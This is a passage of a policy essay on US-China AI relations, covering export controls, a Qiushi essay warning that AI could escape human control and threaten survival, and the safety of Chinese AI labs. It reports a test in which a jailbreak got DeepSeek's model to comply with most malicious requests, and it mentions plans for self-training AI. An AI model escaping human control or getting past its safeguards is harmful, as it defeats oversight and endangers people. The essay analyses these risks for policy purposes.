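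Trump and Xi made no visible progress on the chip controls. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the chip disputes as unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs would test the détente. Xi said the two sides should manage disagreements they couldn't settle immediately. His commerce ministry, however, threatened countermeasures over the new rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Trump called Xi a friend and said they would never have a problem while they were both in charge. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped write the rule, sat beside him.

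### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, the day of the new American rule, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on governing AI. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It says that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

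In July a commentary on Qiushi's website about the Hugging Face break-in had already described loss of control as a real risk and blamed America's market-led approach for paying too little attention to safety. The November essay is less direct about who caused the danger, but it accuses "certain countries" of damaging trust through repeated export controls, and says this has made it hard to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

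The essay's remedies are mild compared with its warning, and it doesn't call for slower development. A follow-up on the Qiushi website repeats its advice to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to build trust from there. That may be sensible diplomacy, but it postpones discussion of the threat to human survival. Some readers take the essay as the journal's view rather than a change in policy. Even so, a Chinese official who wants to discuss loss of control can now cite a Party journal in support.

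### Does pressure help to get a deal?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI, using the controls as a bargaining chip to get a deal that binds both sides.

Amodei wants to keep the restrictions during negotiations, and perhaps afterwards. That is a weaker bargaining position, because the restrictions give China a reason to agree only if agreeing would end them. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the lead over it. (Stan reports that China's commerce ministry also attacked Amodei's essay, but Global Times describes the ministry's remarks as a response to American charges about distillation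 a few days earlier.) Amodei could reply that neither country wants anyone to lose control of a powerful AI, so each should accept some precautions without concessions in return. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a small precedent for this.

Some evidence suggests that pressure keeps Beijing talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, thinks China urgently needs to stop what she calls a spiral of export controls, and so has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with Trump. Xi's unusually warm welcome three days after a damaging new rule fits her view. But Beijing wants the talks to bring relief from the controls, and nothing it has said in public suggests that it would limit its own AI development in return.

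The evidence that pressure destroys trust consists mostly of Chinese complaints, from Geneva in 2024 to Qiushi in 2026, and Beijing would complain about the controls whatever their effect on safety talks. The dates don't support the claim that controls rule out cooperation, since the governments agreed to talk a month after one set of controls and promised guardrails three days after another. But controls may well make it harder to reach agreements that depend on more trust. Hotlines and statements of principle require little, whereas a verified slowdown would require each side to let the other inspect its most valuable laboratories. The two countries had no official AI talks before 2022 to compare with, so nobody can say how much further they would have got without the controls.

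### How careful the Chinese laboratories are

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks outside experts to grade companies on safety. In July 2025 they gave DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) an F. In December both got a D, and Alibaba, graded for the first time, got a D−. Anthropic had the best overall score both times, with a C+. The institute revised its criteria between the two editions and relies heavily on what companies disclose, so DeepSeek's and Zhipu's higher grades may partly reflect the new criteria or fuller disclosure rather than safer practices.

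Tests of the models themselves are less encouraging. In September 2025 CAISI used a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Moonshot did take a precaution with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking material from its training data.

Stafford and colleagues' model predicts that a bitter rival within reach of the leader will take more risks as it falls further behind. Chinese laboratories fell further behind over 2025, but their safety grades rose, so there is no sign yet that the wider gap made them more reckless. The gap could still be one reason their standards were low to begin with, since a laboratory short of chips and time has less of both for safety tests.

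Chinese laboratories' low safety grades aren't good evidence that American pressure made them cut corners. In December 2025 xAI and Meta, which faced no export controls, also got Ds, close to the best Chinese scores. Both were chasing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Being behind may encourage carelessness in any country, or the leading companies may care more about safety for other reasons.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories may also be less worried about the danger. According to jacquesthibs, they increasingly expect AI to match humans but don't seem to take the prospect of far more capable systems as seriously. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI build its own successors without human involvement. Chinese officials may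 be more cautious than the companies. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes policymakers as already preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. If so, regulation from Beijing could slow Zhipu down more than the company's position relative to OpenAI could.
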